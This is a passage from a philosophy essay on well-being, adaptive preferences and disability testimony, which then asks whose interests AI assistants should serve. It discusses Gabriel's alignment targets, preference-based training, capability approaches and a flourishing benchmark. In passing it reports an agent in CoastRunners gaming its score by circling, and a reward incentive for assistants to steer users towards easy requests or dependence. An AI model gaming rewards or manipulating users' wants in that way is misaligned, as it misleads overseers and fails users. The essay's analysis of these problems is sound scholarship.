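Khader warns that women who seem to have adapted are often making sensible bargains. A woman who gives her husband most of the food may be keeping the goodwill of the only person who can support her. She would take both the food and the security if she could, so we can learn little from her conduct about what she thinks is good for her.

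Neither definition can establish the third premise of the argument against subjectivism. If "adaptive" describes how a preference began, the person may still be right about her good, just as the fox may be right that the grapes are sour. If it means that the preference is bad for her, anyone who calls it adaptive has already assumed the premise. Khader was advising people who have to decide how to help, not trying to refute subjectivists, so this isn't a fault in her work. A subjectivist can also accept her last condition as a check, because what a woman would want in better circumstances is close to what she would want if better informed.

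### Disabled people who say they live well

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent, though most outside observers would have expected otherwise. Such interviews are better for learning how people explain their lives than for estimating how many live well.

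According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most disabled people report a much higher quality of life than non-disabled people expect. Avram Hiller's 2023 review found that disabled people still usually rate their lives somewhat lower than non-disabled people rate their own, and much lower with certain disabilities. He concluded that discrimination probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but also found strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives.

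Some philosophers dismiss disabled people's high ratings of their own lives as adaptive preferences. Others accept that the ratings are sincere but think disabled people can't be doing so well, and conclude that subjective theories must be false. The American philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that critics can't discount this testimony by assuming that disability makes a life worse, because that is the question at issue. They need independent evidence that disabled people are mistaken. The encyclopedia adds that the same standard should apply to people who have emigrated, married or had children, since they adapt too.

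"Adaptation" also covers several kinds of change. Suppose a cellist loses the use of one hand. She might learn to conduct, decide that music never mattered much, or get used to the loss. On an objective list that includes achievement, learning to conduct replaces some of what she lost, but deciding that music never mattered much does not. A desire theorist may count both as improvements, because both bring what she wants closer to what she can have.

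Much of the testimony concerns what people do, which others can check. Connie Panzarino wrote in 1990 that she was mostly paralysed and needed an assistant to reposition her every 20 minutes. She also ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, served on several boards, made art with her mouth, and took a blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with her friends. An Aristotelian should be impressed by this life even without considering what Panzarino said about her feelings.

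Nussbaum's own list needed correcting in this respect. Early versions included the use of all five senses, which implied that blind and deaf people couldn't flourish. Since about 2000 it has referred only to using the senses, whichever of them a person has. An objectivist can see this change as progress towards the truth, but it also shows how easily someone drawing up a list can mistake her own way of enjoying a good for the good itself.

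We can take Barnes's warning seriously without accepting what the Bengal widows said. A doctor could have examined them, and the women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds once they had something to compare their lives with. Many disabled people became disabled as adults, so they have already made that comparison, and some are still reluctant to accept a cure. Their reluctance may come partly from the upheaval of changing again, so it doesn't prove that the disability left them no worse off.

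### Needs that people don't value

Psychologists have tested whether some things benefit people regardless of how much they value them. According to self-determination theory, everyone needs autonomy, competence and relatedness. Autonomy means acting willingly and without pressure, so a daughter who gladly follows her father's advice has it. Competence means feeling capable, and relatedness means feeling close to others. In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) reasoned that if meeting a need benefits only people who value it, then meeting the need should be more strongly linked to well-being among people who value it more.

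Their first study covered 324 students in China and 359 in Belgium, mostly aged 16 to 18. The students rated how far their lives met each need and how important it was to them, and answered questions about self-esteem and depression. Those who reported more autonomy and competence had greater well-being, and the connection was about as strong among those who valued these needs less. Relatedness had no connection with well-being once the analysis accounted for the other two needs.

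But probably very few of the students considered the needs unimportant. Average importance ratings ranged from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5, so the study mostly compared people who valued the needs with people who valued them more. The Chinese students' answers about autonomy were also rather inconsistent from one question to the next.

The second study covered 1,051 university students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Having each of the three needs met was associated with feeling energetic, and having the needs for autonomy and relatedness met was also associated with satisfaction with life. These associations were much the same in all four countries. This time Chen and colleagues asked how much students wanted changes in their lives that would meet the needs, rather than how much they valued the needs. A student with close friends may treasure them and want no change, and students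 whose needs were met did tend to want less. The strength of this wish made no clear difference to the associations, but we can learn little from that about people who place no value on friendship or freedom.

Both studies questioned people only once, so they can't show whether meeting the needs made students happier or happier students found the needs easier to meet. The measures of both the needs and the outcomes also relied partly on reports of feeling. One statement about relatedness was "I experience a warm feeling with the people I spend time with". Anyone who agrees with it already likes company, so the answers can't show that friendship benefits people who are indifferent to it.

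Chen and colleagues mention an earlier finding that is closer to Ana's case. Mauricio Carvallo and Shira Gabriel found that people who avoid close relationships and say they don't need them also benefited from acceptance. Ana, who thinks attachments dull the mind, may be wrong about how her evenings with her neighbour affect her. But if the benefit is a better mood, a hedonist can explain it without supposing that friendship is good in itself.

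### Being wrong and being overruled

Even if Ana is wrong about her own good, that alone doesn't give anyone the right to overrule her. A surgeon may correctly believe that an operation would be best for a patient, and the patient may still refuse it. To justify forcing Ana, we would also have to show that we know better than she does, that force would work, that the benefit outweighs what she loses by not running her own life, and that we have the authority to decide. People have often been confident that they knew better and been wrong. The belief that disabled people's lives are hardly worth living has contributed to doctors withholding life-saving treatment from disabled newborns.

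Subjectivism doesn't rule out interference either. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill describes a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks we may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. This justification relies entirely on the man's own wants. So disliking paternalism is no special reason to be a subjectivist, and an objectivist can oppose paternalism as firmly as anyone.

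Khader recommends that development workers discuss possible changes with the people concerned instead of imposing them, and Nussbaum wants governments to provide capabilities that adults may choose not to use. The programme in Andhra Pradesh fits both proposals, since the women could have ignored what they heard. Persuasion also produces better evidence than force, because if the government had made the women attend a clinic, their attendance would not have shown whether they had come to think it good for them.

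### What would settle the question

The best evidence would come from following people as their options change. Suppose a charity can afford evening schools in 50 of 100 villages and chooses the 50 by lot. Researchers first ask all the adults whether they want to learn to read. Five years later, they compare the adults who said no in villages with schools to those who said no in villages without them, on their health, their work and how they judge their own lives. If most of those who said no but later tried the classes said they had been wrong to refuse, objectivists and informed-desire theorists could agree that the original preference had been a poor guide to their good.

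People adapt to good fortune too, so they might praise the schools simply because they had them. Elster suggested that adaptation, unlike learning, reverses when circumstances change back. If some of the schools closed and people went on missing them, they had probably learned something about what was good for them. But if they soon said that reading had never been worth the trouble, their earlier praise would deserve no more trust than their original refusal.

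Some people might learn to read, live for years with better options and no pressure, and still say they had been just as well off before. An objectivist may think they are wrong, but no survey could show it, because the researchers would have to choose a measure. A satisfaction scale would favour the subjectivist, and a test of knowledge would favour the objectivist. As with the grass counter, we would have to rely on our judgement of the case. It would still help to know how common such people are, because if hardly anyone who has tried both lives prefers the narrower one, the two sides will disagree about very few actual people.

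## Whose interests should an artificial agent serve?

Companies that build AI assistants often have to decide whether someone who prefers a narrow life is mistaken, a question philosophers can leave open. Suppose Leela, who believes that she matters less than her brothers, asks an assistant to plan a week of family meals with the best food for the men. The assistant could do as she asks, refuse, or first point out that she will be short of iron. Its developers have to choose which response to train it to give without ever meeting Leela.

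An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers call giving it the right goals *alignment*. Developers need to know whose interests count: Leela's, her brothers', those of the company that sells the assistant, or everybody's. They also need to know what it means to serve someone's interests. A theory of well-being answers the second question directly but the first only in part. It can establish who has interests at all, since nobody can benefit a knife, but not how to weigh Leela's interests against her brothers'.

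### Six possible targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an agent working for one person might follow.

1. *Instructions*: the agent does what she tells it to do.
2. *Expressed intentions*: it does what she means.
3. *Revealed preferences*: it does what her behaviour shows that she prefers.
4. *Informed preferences*: it does what she would want if she were rational and informed.
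5. *Interests*: it does what is best for her, "objectively speaking".
6. *Values*: it does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this.

An agent that follows instructions literally can easily go wrong. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food did too. In a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score did so by going round in circles, and never finished the race. An agent that followed people's intentions would avoid such mistakes, but people can intend things out of ignorance. If it acted on the preferences their behaviour reveals, it would also serve their addictions and malice, and it would learn little about what they want in emergencies, which are rare. Acting on what people would want if they were informed removes mistakes of fact, but Gabriel follows Hume in thinking that a fully informed person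 might still want to harm herself or others.

The third and fourth targets correspond to desire theories, and the fifth to an objective list. A desire theorist could object that Gabriel's fourth and fifth targets are the same, because what is best for a person is whatever that person would want if informed. Gabriel thinks the fifth target has much to recommend it, since most people agree on the main elements of well-being, such as health, shelter, education and relationships. That agreement doesn't extend to whether an active life is better than a comfortable one.

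Gabriel prefers to align agents with values rather than interests alone, because stealing may be in a person's interest, and punishing an innocent scapegoat may be in the interest of a whole society. Values can combine a person's instructions with limits on what the agent may do to others.

He also thinks developers can largely ignore the dispute over whether values are objective, because in practice they can only align an agent with people's *beliefs* about value. He is right about that limit, but the dispute still affects how developers should treat those beliefs. American psychiatrists once agreed that homosexuality was a disorder. A realist would want to know how the psychiatrists had reached that view before building it into an assistant, and so would an expressivist who wanted attitudes she would keep if she were better informed. A conventionalist who thinks agreement makes such judgements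 true would have less reason to ask.

### The case against preferences

Most AI assistants run on language models, programs that learn to produce text from a vast number of examples. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to give answers like the ones people chose. Many researchers describe this as aligning the model with human preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this description is misleading and that preferences would be the wrong target anyway.

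The people who compare the answers are usually judging which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Someone who has no use for a knife can judge which of two knives is better in the same way. Their choices are therefore evidence about the standard for a good answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences in general depend on reasons and values in this way. A system that records only what people chose will miss their reasons, and may misjudge what they would want in a new situation.

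Preferences also change. If Leela learns about anaemia and wants more food, an assistant can follow her better-informed wish. But she might instead take up a new way of life or adapt to an oppressive home, and her later preferences would then be no better informed than her earlier ones. An assistant that serves whatever she wants at the moment may also change what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system that earns rewards for completing requests, and counts rewards across all its conversations, has an incentive to steer people towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Such a system could earn high rewards from a user who had learned to ask for little.

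A subjectivist can accept much of this. But if a person's attitudes determine her good, and an assistant helps form those attitudes, the subjectivist needs to say which influences are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to do so.

They propose that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It would not assume it knew what a person wanted. When she faced a hard choice, it would help her understand the options without pretending that one was best. It would often put her deeper values before a passing request, and might refuse to help her harm others. People with very different theories of well-being could accept these standards. They are less helpful in Leela's case, because the belief that her brothers matter more may be one of her deeper values.

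### Adding to what people can do

Some researchers start from capabilities, or real opportunities, instead. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, object, as Nussbaum does, to measuring a person's well-being on a single scale. They use a formula adapted from Sen:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here *b* is a set of functionings, meaning the things a person does and is. The resources available to her are *x*, the relevant conditions of her society are *s*, and her own characteristics are *c*. The function *f* is how she chooses to use her resources. Her freedom consists of all the sets of functionings she could reach by choosing differently.

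An AI system is one of the resources in *x*. Suppose a travel assistant finds a quicker bus route across town. Ana gets to work sooner, but Ben still can't board a bus in his wheelchair, so the conditions in *s* stop him from using the new resource to travel. An assistant that found him a lift from a neighbour with a suitable van would add to what he can do.

London and Heidari think an AI system assists people only if it helps them advance their own plans while respecting their claim to a basic minimum in each area of life. They want to distinguish assistance from deception, domination and unjustified paternalism, even though any of these might leave someone healthier. They treat the minimum as objective, but above it they give a large role to each person's own priorities. They don't want anyone to automate the assessment, because they expect ethical and technical difficulties.

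Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, propose judging AI tools by their effects on Nussbaum's central capabilities. An assessor would first ask which capabilities a tool affects, and then what determines whether people can really use it. They compare a bicycle in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, with a bicycle in a desert. An online tutor similarly does little for girls whose families won't let them use the phone.

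Ratti and Graves also note that technology can change people's idea of what a capability is. Social media, for example, may have changed what people mean by a close relationship. If so, users who are asked before and after joining whether they have enough friends might report no loss, because they have lowered their standard. This resembles an adaptive preference, except that a product, rather than poverty, has caused it.

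### Testing whether AI helps people flourish

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness. They want developers to build AI that actively helps people to flourish, because a system can obey every safety rule and still flatter people or make them dependent. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are partly describing what their own employers might do.

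Laukkonen and colleagues describe hedonism, desire theories, objective lists and perfectionism without choosing between them. They think virtues help people to achieve worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. This often happens, but when it doesn't, as with the mathematician whose theorems bore her, the theories give conflicting advice. Laukkonen and colleagues would then let the user decide. She could authorise an assistant to hold her to her long-term goals, which they call "consented guidance", but nobody else could set those goals for her. In practice this is close to a desire theory, but their reason for it is respect for people's agency, which an Aristotelian could share.

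*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) takes a more definite position. It presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which covers seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three-quarters of its 1,229 questions have a correct answer, and the rest ask for advice, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Language models playing the part of experts grade the advice against 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it considers long-term effects.

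Each dimension has one score for questions with correct answers, one for advice on that dimension, and one for advice on other subjects that a judge considers relevant to it. Hilliard and colleagues combine these three scores using a geometric mean, the cube root of their product, and then take the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. This penalises uneven results. A model with 90 in six dimensions and 10 in the seventh would have an ordinary average of 79 but a geometric mean of 66.

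Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72, short of the target of 90, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. It scored 88 on finances but only 43 on faith, and would have scored 78 overall without faith. One of the judges was also an OpenAI model, and they say research is mixed on whether models favour their own family. A smaller problem is that the published weights for grading advice total 30.25, but the formula uses 32.5 as the maximum, so even perfect advice would score only 93.

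The benchmark assumes an objective list of goods, and its geometric mean limits how far one good can make up for another. Six of the dimensions come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who also helped lead the Global Flourishing Study. He regards religious community as a path to flourishing, not a part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because surveys show that people active in a church tend to do better in other respects, but that is evidence that faith is a useful means to flourishing. By the same reasoning, work and education should have their own dimensions, since VanderWeele counts them as paths too.

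Gloo, an American company that provides technology to churches and other religious organisations, directed the research. It may benefit commercially if churches come to believe general-purpose models are weak on faith. That is a reason to examine how faith got onto the list, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. Advice also scores higher if it strongly encourages the user to act in line with the dimension being assessed. An atheist who asked about suffering might not welcome that, although advice can also earn a point for sensitivity to different values.

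The questions on character include a large set about what is clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". A model does well on these by knowing American conventions, so the objective list relies partly on a conventional standard. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the test may fit other cultures poorly. They also say that only a long-term study could show whether people flourish after taking a model's advice.

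### Users, companies and everyone else

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that researchers have often studied agents that work for a single person. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also consider the well-being of people other than the user.

The user has an obvious claim, since the assistant acts on her behalf. The company that deploys the assistant has a different kind of claim, because a company has no life that could go well or badly for it. Its interests matter because its owners, staff and customers have lives of their own, and its right to direct the assistant comes from contracts and the law. A shop can reasonably tell its assistant to discuss only its own products, but not to lie about whether they are safe.

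People who never use an assistant can still have claims on how it behaves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories. That doesn't settle whether the model should generate them, because the writers might reasonably object. Gabriel also includes people who have not yet been born. They can't state a preference, and counting what present people want for them is a poor substitute for considering their interests.

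Animals also have interests, but they can't give an artificial agent instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to help build a bomb, while a model may be allowed to help someone run a factory farm more efficiently. A developer who treats the factory farm request as harmless has taken a position on whose suffering counts.

We can use a theory of well-being to identify what can be better or worse off. Under hedonism, that includes anything that feels pleasure or pain. Under a desire theory, it includes anything with desires, and under Kraut's theory it includes even plants, because they can flourish. But someone can believe that an oak flourishes without believing that we owe it anything, so we also need a theory of justice to decide whose interests an artificial agent should serve.

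### Justice for animals, and perhaps for machines

Nussbaum offered such a theory in *Justice for Animals* (2023). She rejects the idea that animals deserve protection because they resemble us, which favours chimpanzees over pigs. She also thinks Bentham's concern with pleasure and pain leaves out too much, since a pig needs company and room to explore as well as freedom from pain. On her view, an animal suffers injustice when someone wrongfully prevents it from getting what matters to it. Each kind of animal therefore needs its own list of capabilities and its own thresholds, and people who know how it lives should help draw these up. Elephants, for example, need space and the company of a herd.

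Nussbaum restricts these claims to creatures that strive for what they want and are sentient, meaning that the world feels some way to them and some things matter to them. She includes mammals, birds and most fish, excludes plants, and is unsure about many invertebrates.

Nussbaum's account of animals is evaluative, like her account of human beings. Killing gazelles is part of how tigers live, but she doesn't infer that a tiger is entitled to gazelles. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she described a zoo that gave a tiger a heavy ball on a rope, so that it could use its strength without killing anything. Someone who took the standard for a tiger's well-being directly from how tigers live would have to say that this tiger was missing something, however satisfied it seemed.

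By Nussbaum's criterion, an AI agent that books flights has no claims of its own unless it is sentient, however skilfully it pursues its goals. Nobody yet has a reliable test for sentience. A language model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to produce them from text written by people who have feelings. A desire theorist might attribute interests to an AI system more readily, if she thinks a goal can be a desire without any feeling.

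Even if an AI system were sentient, it would be hard to say what it should be able to do. Zoologists can learn what elephants need by watching them in the wild, but an AI system has no wild counterpart to observe. Its developers choose what it strives for, and if they trained it to want only to serve customers, they could satisfy all its wants by giving it customers to serve. If a person had such limited wants, we would suspect an adaptive preference. But a person had other needs before she adapted, and it is unclear whether an AI system had any before it was trained. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend taking precautions about sentient AI before anyone knows whether it exists.

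### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

Some developers have published their answers. Anthropic issued a constitution for its assistant, Claude, in January 2026. OpenAI's Model Spec, updated in December 2025, sets out how the company's models should behave.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wants, without being paternalistic. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection; someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour her autonomy. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against their own users. Claude should also weigh harm to third parties, including any non-human beings whose interests matter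 morally. When it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. Anthropic says that Claude's own moral status is deeply uncertain.

OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that use its models, then users' instructions. If following an instruction might not support a user's broader goals or long-term well-being, the assistant should say so, and then respect the user's decision. OpenAI also tells its models not to encourage isolation or emotional dependence, and not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself. To protect other people, it restricts help with serious harm and requires respect for privacy and creators' rights.

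Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI adopts a theory of well-being. Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse on reflection resembles an informed-desire theory. OpenAI's rule about dependence is closer to an objective-list theory, because it also covers users who enjoy being dependent. A desire theorist could still defend the rule by saying that most of these users would regret their dependence. These documents are evidence of what the companies intend, but only tests of the assistants could show whether they behave accordingly.

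### Nine, nine and two

Suppose a council asks an AI agent to choose between two bus services for Ana, her niece Clara, and Ben. The agent scores how well each of them could get to work, the shops and their friends on a scale from 0 to 10. The council has set a minimum score of 5.

| | Ana | Clara | Ben | Total | People below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast buses without ramps | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
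| Slower buses with ramps | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 0 |

If the agent maximises the total, it will choose the fast buses. If it applies a capability threshold of the kind Nussbaum defends, it will choose the slower ones, because Ana's and Clara's gains can't make up for leaving Ben below the minimum.

AI researchers who favour totals often cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that the people and the agent all rank risky options as standard decision theory requires, and that the agent prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. The agent must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. But the theorem doesn't specify the weights, and Harsanyi needed a further argument to make them equal. If the scores in the table measure utility and Ben's score counts *w* times as much as anyone else's, the fast buses score 18 + 2*w* and the slower ones 12 + 6*w*, so the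 slower buses win if *w* is more than 1.5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that rational agents must satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions, and they suggest giving priority to the worst-off in some decisions.

The threshold has problems too. If the council raised the minimum to 7, the slower buses would leave all three people below it, and the fast buses would leave only Ben below it. An agent that minimized the number of people below the threshold would switch to the fast buses. An agent that minimized the total shortfall would keep the slower ones, since the shortfall is 3 points with them and 5 with the fast buses. Now suppose the minimum stays at 5, the fast buses give Ben 4.9, and the slower ones give everyone exactly 5. An agent that applied a strict threshold literally would take 4 points each from Ana and Clara to give Ben a tenth of a point, which no sensible council would want.

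Neither rule depends on a particular theory of well-being, so a desire theorist can insist on a minimum and a list theorist can add up scores. But the theory affects which numbers go into the table. Suppose the agent asks people how satisfied they would be, and Ben, who years ago stopped expecting to go anywhere, answers 6 for the fast buses. The total for the fast buses rises to 24 and nobody scores below 5, so both rules now choose them even though Ben can't board them.

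### A man who hands over his decisions

Tom lets an assistant choose his meals, answer his friends' messages, pick his jobs and tell him how to vote. Its choices have turned out well. He is content and would rather not think about such things.

A hedonist would advise Tom to carry on if he will be happier over his whole life that way. A desire theorist would first want him to know certain facts, including that he is getting worse at making decisions and that his friends believe they are hearing from him. If he still wanted the arrangement, the desire theorist would say it is good for him. Sumner would also ask whether Tom's satisfaction is autonomous, which is doubtful if the assistant chose everything he has read about AI.

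A theorist who puts autonomy on her list would say that Tom loses something even if the assistant chooses better than he would. He might gain more than he loses if he spent the time he saves with his friends, but he has handed his friendships over to the assistant as well. She would advise him to take back at least the decisions that matter most.

Aristotle would object more strongly. He thought that living well consists largely in reasoning well about what to do, and the assistant is doing that reasoning for Tom. He had no objection to advice, and noted that people consult others on important matters when they distrust their own judgement, but those people still take part in the deliberation. On his view, a good assistant would discuss decisions with Tom until he could make them well himself. A hybrid theorist would add that learning to decide well will do Tom little good until he begins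 to care about it.

Nussbaum's later theory lets Tom leave his practical reason unused, but if he does, he may lose it and be unable to resume making his own decisions. The assistant should therefore explain its choices, give him some practice at deciding, and be easy to stop using.

An expressivist could give any of this advice, depending on which norms for caring about Tom she accepts. A conventionalist would look at the customs of Tom's society. If most people there came to live as he does, delegating everything could become part of the local standard of a good life. Companies that sell assistants would then have helped make it true that their customers live well, which is hard to believe.

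Most of these positions agree that Tom should understand what he is giving up and be able to change his mind, though a hedonist might prefer not to tell him if knowing would only worry him. They disagree about whether he is missing anything if he understands and still refuses. Even an Aristotelian who thinks he is needn't want the assistant to overrule him, since being forced to decide is a poor way to learn to reason well. His vote is different because other people have to live under the government he helps to choose. If millions of people voted as one assistant told them to, its developer would have enormous political power, even if they were all content.

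### Imposed lists and distorted preferences

Developers who build their own list of goods into an assistant may get the list wrong. Doctors, philosophers and governments have all made such mistakes, but developers can make them on a larger scale. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use AI systems every month. If one company's assistant urged all its users towards the same kind of life, the mistake would also be harder to discover, because fewer people would be living differently. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore want many institutions and communities to shape these systems. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to conform to the Communist Party's "core socialist values".

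Even a developer who leaves people's preferences alone has to decide which preferences to measure and when, so this approach isn't neutral. A company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to measure what they enjoy in the moment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that a person may click on a link that neither benefits her nor reflects her values. Preferences shaped by deprivation are another problem, because an assistant that served them efficiently would make a bad situation easier to live with and less likely to change.

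The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* (2026) describes a paper arguing that users should be able to turn on a well-being mode. The mode would sometimes push back, and developers would judge it by whether people make lasting progress and have fewer regrets. This would suit someone who already wants to spend less time online, but it would do little for Leela, who has no complaint and so no reason to turn it on.

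Another proposal is to ask the public. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, worked with Anthropic to recruit about a thousand people to draft principles for a model. The resulting model showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. Principles drafted this way have more legitimacy than ones a company writes alone. But a majority can be wrong about what is good for a minority, and if the people Leela grew up with drafted the principles, they might write her place at the table into them.

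Imposing a list is least dangerous for basic goods such as food, health and safety, on which societies and theories of well-being largely agree. Distorted preferences also do the most damage there. So developers have good reason to make an assistant mention Leela's iron without being asked, as the health programme in Andhra Pradesh raised the subject of clean water. They have much less reason to make it keep telling Tom to live more actively, because that ideal is disputed, and if they are wrong, they will have pressed it on everyone who uses the assistant.

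Even with Leela, the assistant should ask before it advises. Khader warned that what looks like adaptation may be a sensible bargain, and an assistant that has seen only a meal plan can't tell whether Leela has accepted her position or is managing it as well as anyone could. Her brothers may also read her messages.
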